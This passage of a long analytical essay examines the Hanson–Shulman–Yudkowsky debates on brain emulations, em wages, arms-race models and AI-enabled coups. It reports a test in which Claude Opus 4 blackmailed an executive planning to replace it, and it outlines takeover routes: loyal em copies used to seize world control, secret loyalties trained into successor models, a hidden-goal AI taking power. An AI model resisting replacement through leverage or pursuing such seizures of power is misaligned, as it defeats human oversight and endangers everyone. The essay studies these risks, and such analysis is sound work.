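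Hanson allowed for some exceptions. He thought training ems would resemble writing software, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so sellers might charge well above the running cost to recover what they had spent on training. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep its price up. Shulman expected most of the extra income to go to whoever had paid for the training, since investors could choose among many ems who wanted to be trained.

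### Living from property

Hanson expected people's wages to collapse but thought they could still get richer. Total wealth would rise, so anyone who owned a typical mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lent to ems, would gain more from investments than they lost in wages. He advised readers to diversify, and even to try to sell part of their future wages in exchange for other assets. If governments had to help the losers, he wanted them to tax ems and copying instead of banning them, though he admitted that politicians often fail to find deals that benefit everyone. He also opposed delaying ems, because the longer people waited, the cheaper computers would be when ems arrived, and the more easily copies of the first few dozen ems could fill almost every job.

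Hanson expanded the forecast into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). His claim about property is more plausible if growth is as fast as he expected. If the economy doubled every month and a person's investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But people with no investments would gain nothing, and the World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorer half of humanity owned just 2% of the world's wealth.

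According to Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson put the odds that the book's forecast was completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. He meant the book as an example of how to study the future in detail. Caplan, the economist who had taken his side on foom, was disappointed. Writing for Econlib (2016), he granted the technology for the sake of argument but thought Hanson's reasoning about society was not rigorous enough.

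Hanson thought competition among copied workers would produce this kind of economy. He expected people to keep their property in it and did not think the result would be bad. Shulman also thought this economy would emerge unless somebody prevented it, but he expected people to lose their property and thought the outcome would be terrible. Yudkowsky agreed with Shulman about the outcome but doubted that this economy would emerge. Hanson's forecast relied on engineers finding software shortcuts that would make ems several orders of magnitude cheaper. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do that without driving the ems insane could also make them smarter, so the world would not stay as Hanson described it.

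### The Alices and the Bobs

On 23 November 2008 Shulman argued that people would not keep their property even if the rest of Hanson's forecast came true. He imagined a Google data centre with millions of programmers, all copies of one em called Alice, who specialise in a particular programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the same work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their computers, so Google plans to shut them down. Retraining every Alice would waste money when Google can train one em and copy it.

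Shulman asked whether the Alices would accept deletion without resisting. They are a close group of millions who know what is coming, and most other ems expect the same for themselves and might help. He thought the ability to use politics or violence often depends more on numbers, skills and access to weapons than on legal ownership. The owners would therefore probably lose their property unless they could make whole families of ems accept deletion. But if they could, somebody could use the same methods to build an obedient population of ems and take over the world.

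In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), the post in which Hanson introduced the scenario to the debate, Shulman pointed out that ems could endanger humans through ordinary redistribution, without a revolt. If the ems vastly outnumbered people and divided everything equally, each person's share could be too small to live on. Shulman added that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the murder and dispossession of a minority richer than its neighbours.

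Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He wrote that ordinary people in poor cultures had accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that most of these cultures were not totalitarian. Wealth, he argued, allowed rich societies to see death differently. He thought farming and industry had also seemed immoral at first, and had spread because the groups that adopted them became so much more successful.

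He suggested several ways to prevent revolts:

- Fit ems' bodies with devices that can track and disable them when a loan goes unpaid.
- Introduce new versions gradually, so that rebels find it harder to agree on a time to act.
- Keep copies that will become obsolete together in different places.
- Train copies of the same person for different jobs, so that some survive when one skill loses its value.
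- Choose ems with no history of revolt, even in simulations designed to provoke one.
- Have other copies of the same person own the computers and do the shutting down.

Some of these measures make revolt harder, while others give ems less reason to revolt. If other Alices have learned the new language, an Alice facing deletion may think she is losing only some recent memories. In 1994 Hanson compared this to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and predicted that evolution would favour ems who felt that way.

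Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and said they supported his point that Hanson's economy required powerful means of control. He asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use them to establish a singleton. Hanson did not give a probability, but answered that lenders can already repossess cars and employers can check whether applicants have a peaceful record, and that neither comes close to producing a totalitarian world government.

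Hanson was right that a landlord can evict a tenant without being able to conquer the world. The owner of a data centre can rely on the police, whereas someone trying to take over the world needs ems who stay loyal while armed and fighting other states. But his historical examples are weak evidence that ems would accept deletion, because slaves and peasants often did rebel. Hanson had said so himself in 1994, when he warned against treating ems as property and recommended integrating them into society. He argued that short people don't rise up and kill tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next. The Alices, who live together and share one trade, are much more like the segregated groups he expected to cause trouble.

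Hanson also said owners might have to promise ems retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality. He thought cultures able to avoid such promises would have a substantial advantage. But storing an em without running it might cost very little. The LessWrong memo estimates that an em's synapses and connections would fill 3 to 5 petabytes, and puts ordinary cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month. That is roughly $80,000 a month, or 0.3% of the cost of running the em full time. If storage and chips get cheaper at the same rate, an owner could promise never to erase anyone and lose very little to competitors who refused. It is less clear whether the Alices would accept being stored with no set date for waking.

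### People who do not exist yet

The debate then moved to whether this economy would be good for everyone. Shulman thought that largely selfish people would probably avoid Hanson's scenario if they could make a deal with each other. Hanson answered that if people who might come to exist could take part in the deal, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. He added that a free labour market should be Pareto optimal if there are no externalities (costs to outsiders), so no deal could make everyone better off.

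An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. That is a low standard, since a world in which one person owns everything can meet it. Meeting the standard also doesn't show that the em economy is better than a world without ems, in which a worker with no savings might be much better off. Shulman would not have accepted the assumption that there were no externalities. If every new copy makes a revolt slightly more likely, copying increases the risk to people who never agreed to it.

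Shulman replied that possible people cannot take part in a deal today. He reminded Hanson that in an earlier post, "Morality Is Overrated", he had preferred deals between living people to moral demands on behalf of future generations and other powerless groups. Hanson then pointed out that no ems existed yet, and that anyone who could save some capital would gain enormously from letting the number of ems grow without restraint.

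These replies give different reasons for allowing the copying. If never existing counts as a loss, preventing even one copy harms somebody, and no limit on copying can be good for everyone. If it doesn't, the interests of possible ems give nobody a reason to create them, and only people alive now matter. In his last reply, Hanson appeals to the interests of people alive now, but his argument works only for those who have capital and keep it. His case that the outcome would be good for people alive now therefore depends on the claim about property that Shulman had attacked.

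Hanson could still say that the ems would be glad to exist, as most poor people in history presumably were. But competition selects for ems who readily agree to be copied, so their agreement tells us little about how good their lives are. Their agreement would not protect stolen copies either. In 1994 he warned that thieves who obtained one copy might torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

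### Brain emulation since 2008

Hanson expected ems to come first partly because AI seemed so far away. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their fields had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%, and that progress wasn't noticeably accelerating. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. This estimate now looks badly wrong, and brain emulation has progressed much more slowly than AI.

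*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or would know it was missing. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded every electrical spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation.

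Researchers have made more progress on mapping how neurons connect. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. A few months earlier, the company Eon Systems had used a model of 139,255 fly neurons to make a simulated body walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form memories.

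After people online appeared to make the newly mapped fly play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". He explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a map shows how many connections there are between neurons but not how strong or fast they are, so modellers have to guess these values or fit them to other data. The fly that played Beat Saber had trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

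The closest anyone has come to emulating a human brain is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai, which had 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 chips. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reports that it ran at 1/120 of real speed, and that the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. He thinks the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful.

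Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would be of little use in Hanson's economy, where the point is to copy someone, such as a lawyer, who already knows the job. If it also could not form memories, it could not learn the job.

AI might speed this work up, but the LessWrong memo argues that even if AI as capable as people arrived tomorrow, an emulation would probably take at least another year, because engineers would still have to test their methods on mice and then slice, stain and photograph a human brain. The ems would then have to compete with AI. By the memo's calculation, the chips needed for one em could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. In Shulman's terms, the ems would be the Alices and the AIs the Bobs.

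### AI agents as copied workers

Hanson's model of wages applies to any skilled labour that is cheap to copy, not only to ems. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, already meet this condition for many kinds of work. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. By the memo's figures, the text of a 2,000-word document costs between 3 and 9 cents from an AI, while a professional charging $200 an hour might take several hours to write it. When a better model comes out, customers switch to it and the company eventually retires the old one, much as Google planned to retire the Alices.

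Hanson's reassurances are harder to apply to today's AIs. He relied on ems' human attitudes and their stake in property rights. Today's AIs own nothing, and their developers receive the money that customers pay for their work. This makes the owners' position simpler for now, but it also leaves the AIs with no property to lose if the system collapses. In a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it, which is roughly what Shulman feared from the Alices. But the test was artificial, and developers have retired many models without any trouble.

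Hanson's moral argument also applies poorly to present AIs. Nobody asks an AI whether its next copy would have a life worth living, and developers can train a model to answer yes. Nobody knows whether present AIs have experiences. If they do not, there is no population of poor minds to worry about, and only people who need wages are in danger.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Barnett worked out what copied labour would do to human wages if machines could replace people in every job, including physical ones, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI. He models output as Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is buildings and machinery, and W is land or any other resource that nobody can make more of. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output,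 which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c.

Suppose AI multiplies labour by a thousand. If nothing else changes and a is 0.6, the wage falls to about 6% of its old level. The em table uses this calculation. But AIs can also build factories. If machinery grows a thousandfold as well, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−c). If c is 0.1, the wage falls by half, and doubling the productivity of technology would restore it. Whether wages fall therefore depends on how quickly AI improves technology compared with how quickly land and other fixed resources become scarce.

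Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by only 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AIs lowers wages. Before the industrial revolution, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because some workers would die and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. With AIs that need less than people do, wages could stay below that level. AIs might also make food more expensive if their owners could outbid farmers for land. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three within a century.

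Many economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. Barnett agrees that trade would still benefit both sides, but points out that this puts no lower limit on wages. If an AI costs $1 an hour and does ten hours of a person's work in that time, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than ten cents an hour.

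Restrepo reaches a related result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes ten hours on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, the wage can be as high as $20 an hour, and it rises if other demand makes chips more expensive. Restrepo also thinks that people may keep some work that the economy does not need in order to grow. That could include performing or caring for others, if customers want a person to do it and have the income to pay for it.

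Stable wages during the early years of AI are weak evidence that wages will stay stable. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. Suppose that building a house takes ten tasks and machines learn to do nine of them cheaply. Builders can put up more houses, so they need more people for the tenth task and will pay them more. Once machines can do the tenth task too, the wage falls to what the machines cost. Korinek also notes that tax systems depend on people earning money from work. A collapse in wages would therefore cut government revenue just when more people needed help.

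Barnett says explicitly that his forecast is about wages and that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work* (2025), he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil go further and argue that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off, because they also receive income from investments and other sources. Hanson said something similar in 1994. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil all work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

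People with no investments would depend on governments to give them a share, and their power to demand one might weaken as their wages fell. Workers have some of that power because they can strike and because governments need their taxes and the soldiers they supply. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers the related danger that human-level AI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic and egalitarian institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Unlike Shulman's scenario, it would not require the workers to revolt, because the owners of the machines could keep their property while everyone else lost the power to claim a share of it.

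## Arms races and seizure of power by the first developer

In 2008, Carl Shulman and James Miller described the danger that whoever first develops ems or AI might use them to take power from everyone else. Rivals who fear this might race to be first and neglect safety. This danger requires neither an AI with the wrong goals nor a crowded economy of copied workers. The ems or AIs may do exactly what their owners want, and the harm comes from the owners' aims or from the risks the owners take to win.

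Shulman made his main case on 22 November in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". His argument starts when a project can run an em of one of its engineers for less than it costs to hire another. Until then, the project needs thousands of skilled people, who are hard to find and slow to train, but afterwards it needs only more computers.

### How hardware speeds up research

Shulman described the project with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving em design. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises with s because better designs need less computing. If all the hardware runs researchers, knowledge grows at the rate ds/dt = h·e(s).

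He claimed that steady doubling requires e to be a very specific function of s, and that this function must be different for each value of h. With much less hardware, progress would slow to a crawl, and with ten times more, it would explode.

Taken literally, the claim about functions is wrong. Suppose e = c·s, so that twice the knowledge lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Then ds/dt = h·c·s, and knowledge doubles every ln 2/(h·c) years. The doubling is steady for any value of h, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. Shulman would be right if he meant one particular doubling time, such as the month that Hanson expected for the economy, because c would then have to change whenever h did. In his equation, a fixed amount of hardware affects only the pace, so a project with ten times as much goes through the same stages in a tenth of the time, whatever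 the function is.

His argument doesn't need the claim, because a large enough change in pace is sufficient. Suppose 5,000 engineers have worked for ten years, a total of 50,000 researcher-years, and a government then gives them enough computers to run ten million ems. If efficiency is proportional to knowledge, both double in about 30 hours. If efficiency grows only with the square root of knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the design still becomes about a hundred times more efficient within a year. Under the same assumption, with only 100,000 ems initially, it would become twice as efficient in that year.

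These figures favor Shulman's argument because they assume that ten million researchers can divide up the work as well as 5,000 can, and that experiments need no computers of their own.

He thought a government could give its project a large share of the country's data centres. A private firm would probably lose the technology to its government as soon as officials understood it. If the firm stayed hidden, its ems could write books, music and games to sell anonymously online. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and promise them almost anything or blackmail them.

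### From loyal copies to world government

In his comments on Hanson's post about ems, Shulman described how a national project could go on to rule the world:

1. The state scans only a few people, whom it chooses for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty.
2. It tests the copies' loyalty more thoroughly than anyone could test a person, running some of them until they break. It regularly replaces working copies with saved ones, so that their opinions have no time to drift.
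3. Some copies control military robots, and others watch the population closely enough to make rebellion impossible.
4. The rest do research at thousands or millions of times human speed, which soon adds up to billions of person-years.
5. With the resulting technology, the state builds new infrastructure within days and extends its control to the rest of the planet.

Shulman noted that foreign powers could not attack the project without starting a nuclear war, as with any nuclear state today. But nuclear weapons protect the rivals too, so the last step works only if the ems find a way to disarm them.

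Hanson thought the argument rested on a basic mistake about costs. Suppose an em costs $10 an hour to run and could earn $100 an hour at another firm. If its maker uses it for research instead, the maker gives up $100 an hour, the same amount anyone else would pay to rent such an em for that research. Yudkowsky replied that the maker gets its ems wholesale while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage compounds.

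Hanson is right if the maker can rent out any number of ems at $100 an hour. But each additional em lowers the rental price of all the others, so a monopolist would stop renting out more well before the price fell to the $10 running cost. From then on, another em for its own laboratory would cost it only $10 an hour, while rivals would still pay the market price. Once several firms rent out ems, competition pushes the price down to the running cost and the advantage disappears. The objection therefore matters more the longer the monopoly lasts.

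Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman answered that lending requires secure contracts and property. If a firm went through an intelligence explosion on borrowed money, its creditors would have to rely on its honour to be repaid.

Hanson also expected the secret to leak. Shulman pointed out that companies such as Google keep some technical secrets for months, and that militaries keep them for much longer when their people support the cause. He said the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from the Nazis better than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism.

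Secrecy therefore depends on loyalty, and Hanson doubted that copies would be loyal enough. A firm seeking profits would scan people who stayed sane as ems and could earn high wages, and few of them would be fanatics. He pointed out that twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. This is a good objection to a conspiracy by an ordinary firm, but it is weaker against a government that selects for loyalty from the start and replaces each copy before it has time to quarrel with the others.

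Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman protested that he did not think peace was impossible. He wrote that if a winner-take-all technology was in sight, people would have to either trust the leading developer's motives or make treaties backed by inspection, and that he preferred treaties.

### Racing to be first

In a post also dated 22 November, Miller explained how a race could begin years before ems were useful. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that it had made an em, even one that thought at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then expect falling computer prices to make ems cheap. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions of dollars to develop them first.

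Miller thought the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather both go slowly and make the ems safe than both rush, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Miller gave no numbers, so the table below uses illustrative ones. Winning is worth 100 to either side, losing to the other side is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time. Whenever the winner has rushed, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

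| | China goes slowly | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US goes slowly** | US 60, China 60 | US 23, China 65 |
| **US rushes** | US 65, China 23 | US 42, China 42 |

If China goes slowly, the US gets 65 by rushing and 60 by going slowly. If China rushes, the US gets 42 by rushing and 23 by going slowly. The US therefore rushes in either case. So does China, and both end up with 42 when they could have had 60 by going slowly. Miller hoped that the US would have such a large lead that China would not try to catch up and the US could afford to be careful, but he doubted this would happen because China was growing so fast.

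Five days later Yudkowsky described how little time a winner might need. He imagined a world that already had nanotechnology and very fast computers, in which one state developed sane, working em researchers a day before its rivals, whose ems still had seizures and memory faults. At ten thousand times human speed, the leading state's ems would experience more than a year in the first hour. If they used that year to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, they would experience about eleven years in the second hour. If they used those years to reach a million times human speed, they would experience about 2,500 years in the remaining 22 hours of their lead.

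The state could publish its methods so that everyone kept up, but it would have to trust every other state not to keep a method secret. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, because he thought somebody would use such computers to build an unFriendly AI first. He also said that the advantage would disappear if ems arrived while computers were still slow. Ems running at a hundredth of human speed would get only fourteen minutes of thinking from a day's lead. If one em would need about 20,000 of today's best chips, as estimated, this slower start is more likely.

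### When expecting a war helps to cause one

Hanson answered all three on 29 November in "Total Tech Wars". Every new technology helps some people more than others, so people can describe it as a contest. They can also treat any contest as a total war, in which the other side wants complete victory and every gain for one side is a loss for the other. Someone who believes this will refuse to trade, share or tolerate disagreement at home. Hanson wrote that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does.

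Hanson accepted that ems would be the largest disruption he could foresee, and that a group might gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap. If the group thought it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into military power. Anyone with good enough reason to expect this might have to prepare for war too. But he did not see why ems should be more likely to cause a war than other big technologies, and he warned against careless talk that others could take as a sign of hostile plans. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

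Changing one number in Miller's game shows Hanson's worry. Suppose losing to the other side is worth 60 instead of 20, because the winner will trade with the loser and leave it alone. Going slowly is now worth 80 against a careful rival, compared with 69 for rushing. Against a rival that rushes, going slowly is worth 48 and rushing 56. Each side does best by matching the other, so it should go slowly if it thinks the other is less than about 57% likely to rush. Alarming speeches could then start a race that neither side wanted. In Miller's version they would make no difference, because both sides would rush anyway.

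Hanson asked Shulman to imagine the choices of people who thought the chance of war was low. Miller said this made him think of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. He later suggested asking what the mathematician John von Neumann would do, since von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. The two examples support opposite conclusions, because Chamberlain trusted an enemy who wanted war, while von Neumann's advice would have started a nuclear war that has never happened.

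Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" and preferred "winner take all". He meant that the technology would give somebody the option of taking over, possibly without any fighting. He argued that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecies could occur only in the steep landscape, one of his three technological landscapes, where sharing discoveries stops a leader from pulling ahead. In the landscape with cliffs, a project could leave the sharing agreement, watch what the others published, keep its own results private, and still take over.

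If AI has cliffs, as Yudkowsky thought, better expectations cannot prevent a winner from appearing, but they can affect how carefully projects work beforehand and whether the projects sign an agreement in time. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, since he mentioned binding agreements that the parties might enforce by continuous monitoring or by reading each other's source code. He also said he had tried to reduce conflict over which AI to build. He meant his proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", to be abstract enough for projects with different politics to support, because they would be less likely to cooperate if one wanted a libertarian AI and another a social democratic one.

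### Ems that sacrifice themselves

Shulman returned to loyal copies in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He used "superorganism" for a group of related ems who are each willing to die for the group's aims. Such a group would have an economic advantage because it could save an em at its most alert, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold. Some people already have views that would let them accept such copying and deletion. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

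In one of Shulman's examples, a country of superorganisms is at war with a country of ordinary, self-concerned individuals. Either side can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Each individual would face a 90% chance of death, which would deter their country from attacking. The superorganisms would lose copies that they could replace after building new hardware. If their numbers doubled every month, they would recover in a little over three months. Nuclear deterrence, which still protected the rivals in Shulman's 2008 scenario, might therefore fail.

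The example leaves out some reasons for caution. A country that loses nine-tenths of its computers is weak for several months, during which a third country could attack it. Leaders planning a first strike also have to be sure it will work. But deterrence depends on fear of loss, and Shulman was right that ems who care little about individual copies would have less to fear.

Shulman thought the same ems could make treaties easier to enforce. Two countries that distrust each other could form an inspection team with copies of ems from both sides. The inspectors would work inside a tamper-resistant program whose code everyone could read, and could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets. Afterwards, the countries would return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they would remember nothing that could help in a later attack. This would provide the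 inspections Shulman had called for in 2008, and he thought people could build a singleton by adding more countries to the arrangement.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued that shared values are common in small groups, such as teams, but much rarer in nations, because they are hard to maintain at scale. He added that copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, so a group that keeps returning to one saved em will innovate less. He thought property and contracts could provide most of the same benefits as shared values. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. He concluded that organisations of ems would be at most somewhat larger than today's organisations.

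This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would win a long economic competition, but it is less convincing about a sudden seizure of power. A government that needs an obedient army for a few weeks can accept some loss of innovation, and a contract about when an em's life ends will not stop that government from attacking its neighbours.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, extended Miller's kind of race to n teams. Each team has a skill x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level p between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − p builds the first AI, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster.

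A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − d to every other team, where d measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If d is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If d is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every team's skill level, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety p, the second team can catch up by cutting its own safety to p − g. Winning would then be worth p − g to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth p(1 − d). The second team holds back only if p is no more than g/d, so g/d is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity (d = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

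If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, they all choose the same safety level p. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each additional win is worth p·d. But the team also takes an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when p = μ/(d·n). In a third version, each team knows only its own skill, and the less skilled teams take the greatest risks. The table shows the chance of disaster given by the formulas.

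| Teams | Enmity d | Maximum skill μ | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The race is safer when winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners. Surprisingly, it is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to take more risk to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They also consider keeping knowledge private, but admit that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust needed for an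 agreement.

In the model, one team wins and precautions always slow a team down. The second assumption is too simple, because customers and armies want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work also helps a team compete. The result about information is most relevant to precautions against disasters that buyers cannot foresee.

### Using AI to stage a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply much of Shulman's argument to AI and to struggles for power within a country. They note that even dictators need other people, because soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. If AI can do all these jobs, a leader may be able to seize power without anyone's cooperation.

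A president might demand military robots that put the president's orders above the law, perhaps during a crisis in which the army has little time to object. The head of an AI company might instead give its models a secret loyalty. If AIs do most of the company's research, they could build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of those successors control weapons. A small group might also keep the best models for itself and use them to plan a coup, invent weapons or hack into the army's robots. Davidson and colleagues note that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene.

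A short lead could be enough for the first developer to seize power. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI software will make three years' progress in the first four months after AIs take over all AI research. A project that was four months ahead might then have an advantage as large as ChatGPT's over GPT-2. Rivals took about four months to match some of the main advances of 2024 and 2025, so an ordinary lead could become an enormous advantage in capability. A coup in the country that leads in AI might therefore give its organisers control over the rest of the world.

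Hanson's remark about quarrelling twins is less reassuring for AIs than for ems, because an em comes with the loyalties of the person whose brain it copies, whereas developers train an AI's behaviour. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, a model passed its preference for owls to a copy of the same model through lists of numbers, which suggests some traits can spread without being visible in the data. But a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to help one person seize power, and Davidson and colleagues say that today's methods of training models to deceive people are basic and easy to discover.

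Poor control over AIs is also a problem for anyone who wants to use them in a coup. If developers cannot tell what goals a model has, the person who gives it an army cannot know that it will hand over power afterwards. Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger of a coup exists whether or not AI is aligned. A misaligned AI that hides its goals might help somebody take over and then take power itself. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove that possibility, but an aligned AI could still serve one ruler permanently.

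They want companies to check their models for secret loyalties, tell outsiders what their models can do, and give several independent groups access to them. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

Some of this conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*. Merging all the projects into one would end the race but leave nobody outside it with the skill to check its AI. Publishing what each model can do would make a secret seizure of power harder, but every competitor would also learn how far behind it was. The conflict is smaller if companies give the information to courts, legislators and independent auditors instead of to their rivals. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single central project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

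### The United States and China in 2026

The two countries in Miller's example are now the main rivals in AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has said beating China is what matters most in the AI race. In September 2026, however, the White House announced that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. It was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

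The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to share AI testing methods. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this information is good to share because it can make precautions easier for both sides without revealing how close either is to winning. But neither the shared testing methods nor the incident channel would slow the race.

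Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work, and that the US was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies.

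The details of the agreement affect the risk of coups as well as wars. If it keeps many soldiers and officers in the chain of command, they can still refuse an illegal order. But if it requires only that some human decides, it would allow a president to command an army of machines personally.

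## Whether a single world authority is the danger or the remedy

An authority strong enough to stop an arms race would also be strong enough to take power from everyone else permanently. In 2008 Yudkowsky was more afraid of a future without such an authority, while Hanson was more afraid of attempts to create one. They disagreed partly because their forecasts differed and partly because they wanted to preserve different things.

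### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that any singleton could prevent every threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent AI, or an uploaded person who had become superintelligent and taken over. Bostrom also included a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it, everyone else is worse off staying out than joining, so the code can spread to everyone without any government. All these singletons can solve problems that require everybody's cooperation. Some might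 do little else, and an AI that only guaranteed security might be almost invisible in daily life.

Yudkowsky had protested that being able to control the world is different from doing so, and a project might gain that ability without seeking it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a large intelligence explosion after which the first project to build human-level AI ends up acting as the world's government. The project would then have to decide whether and how to use that power.

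Hanson replied that other people might not wait for the decision. Someone who steps on an ant is hardly fighting a war, but an ant that understood what was happening might see it as one. If the person has badly underestimated the ant, announcing the plan to step on it is a serious mistake. An AI project that could not take over the world might therefore start a conflict by saying that it would.

### Yudkowsky's case for common rules

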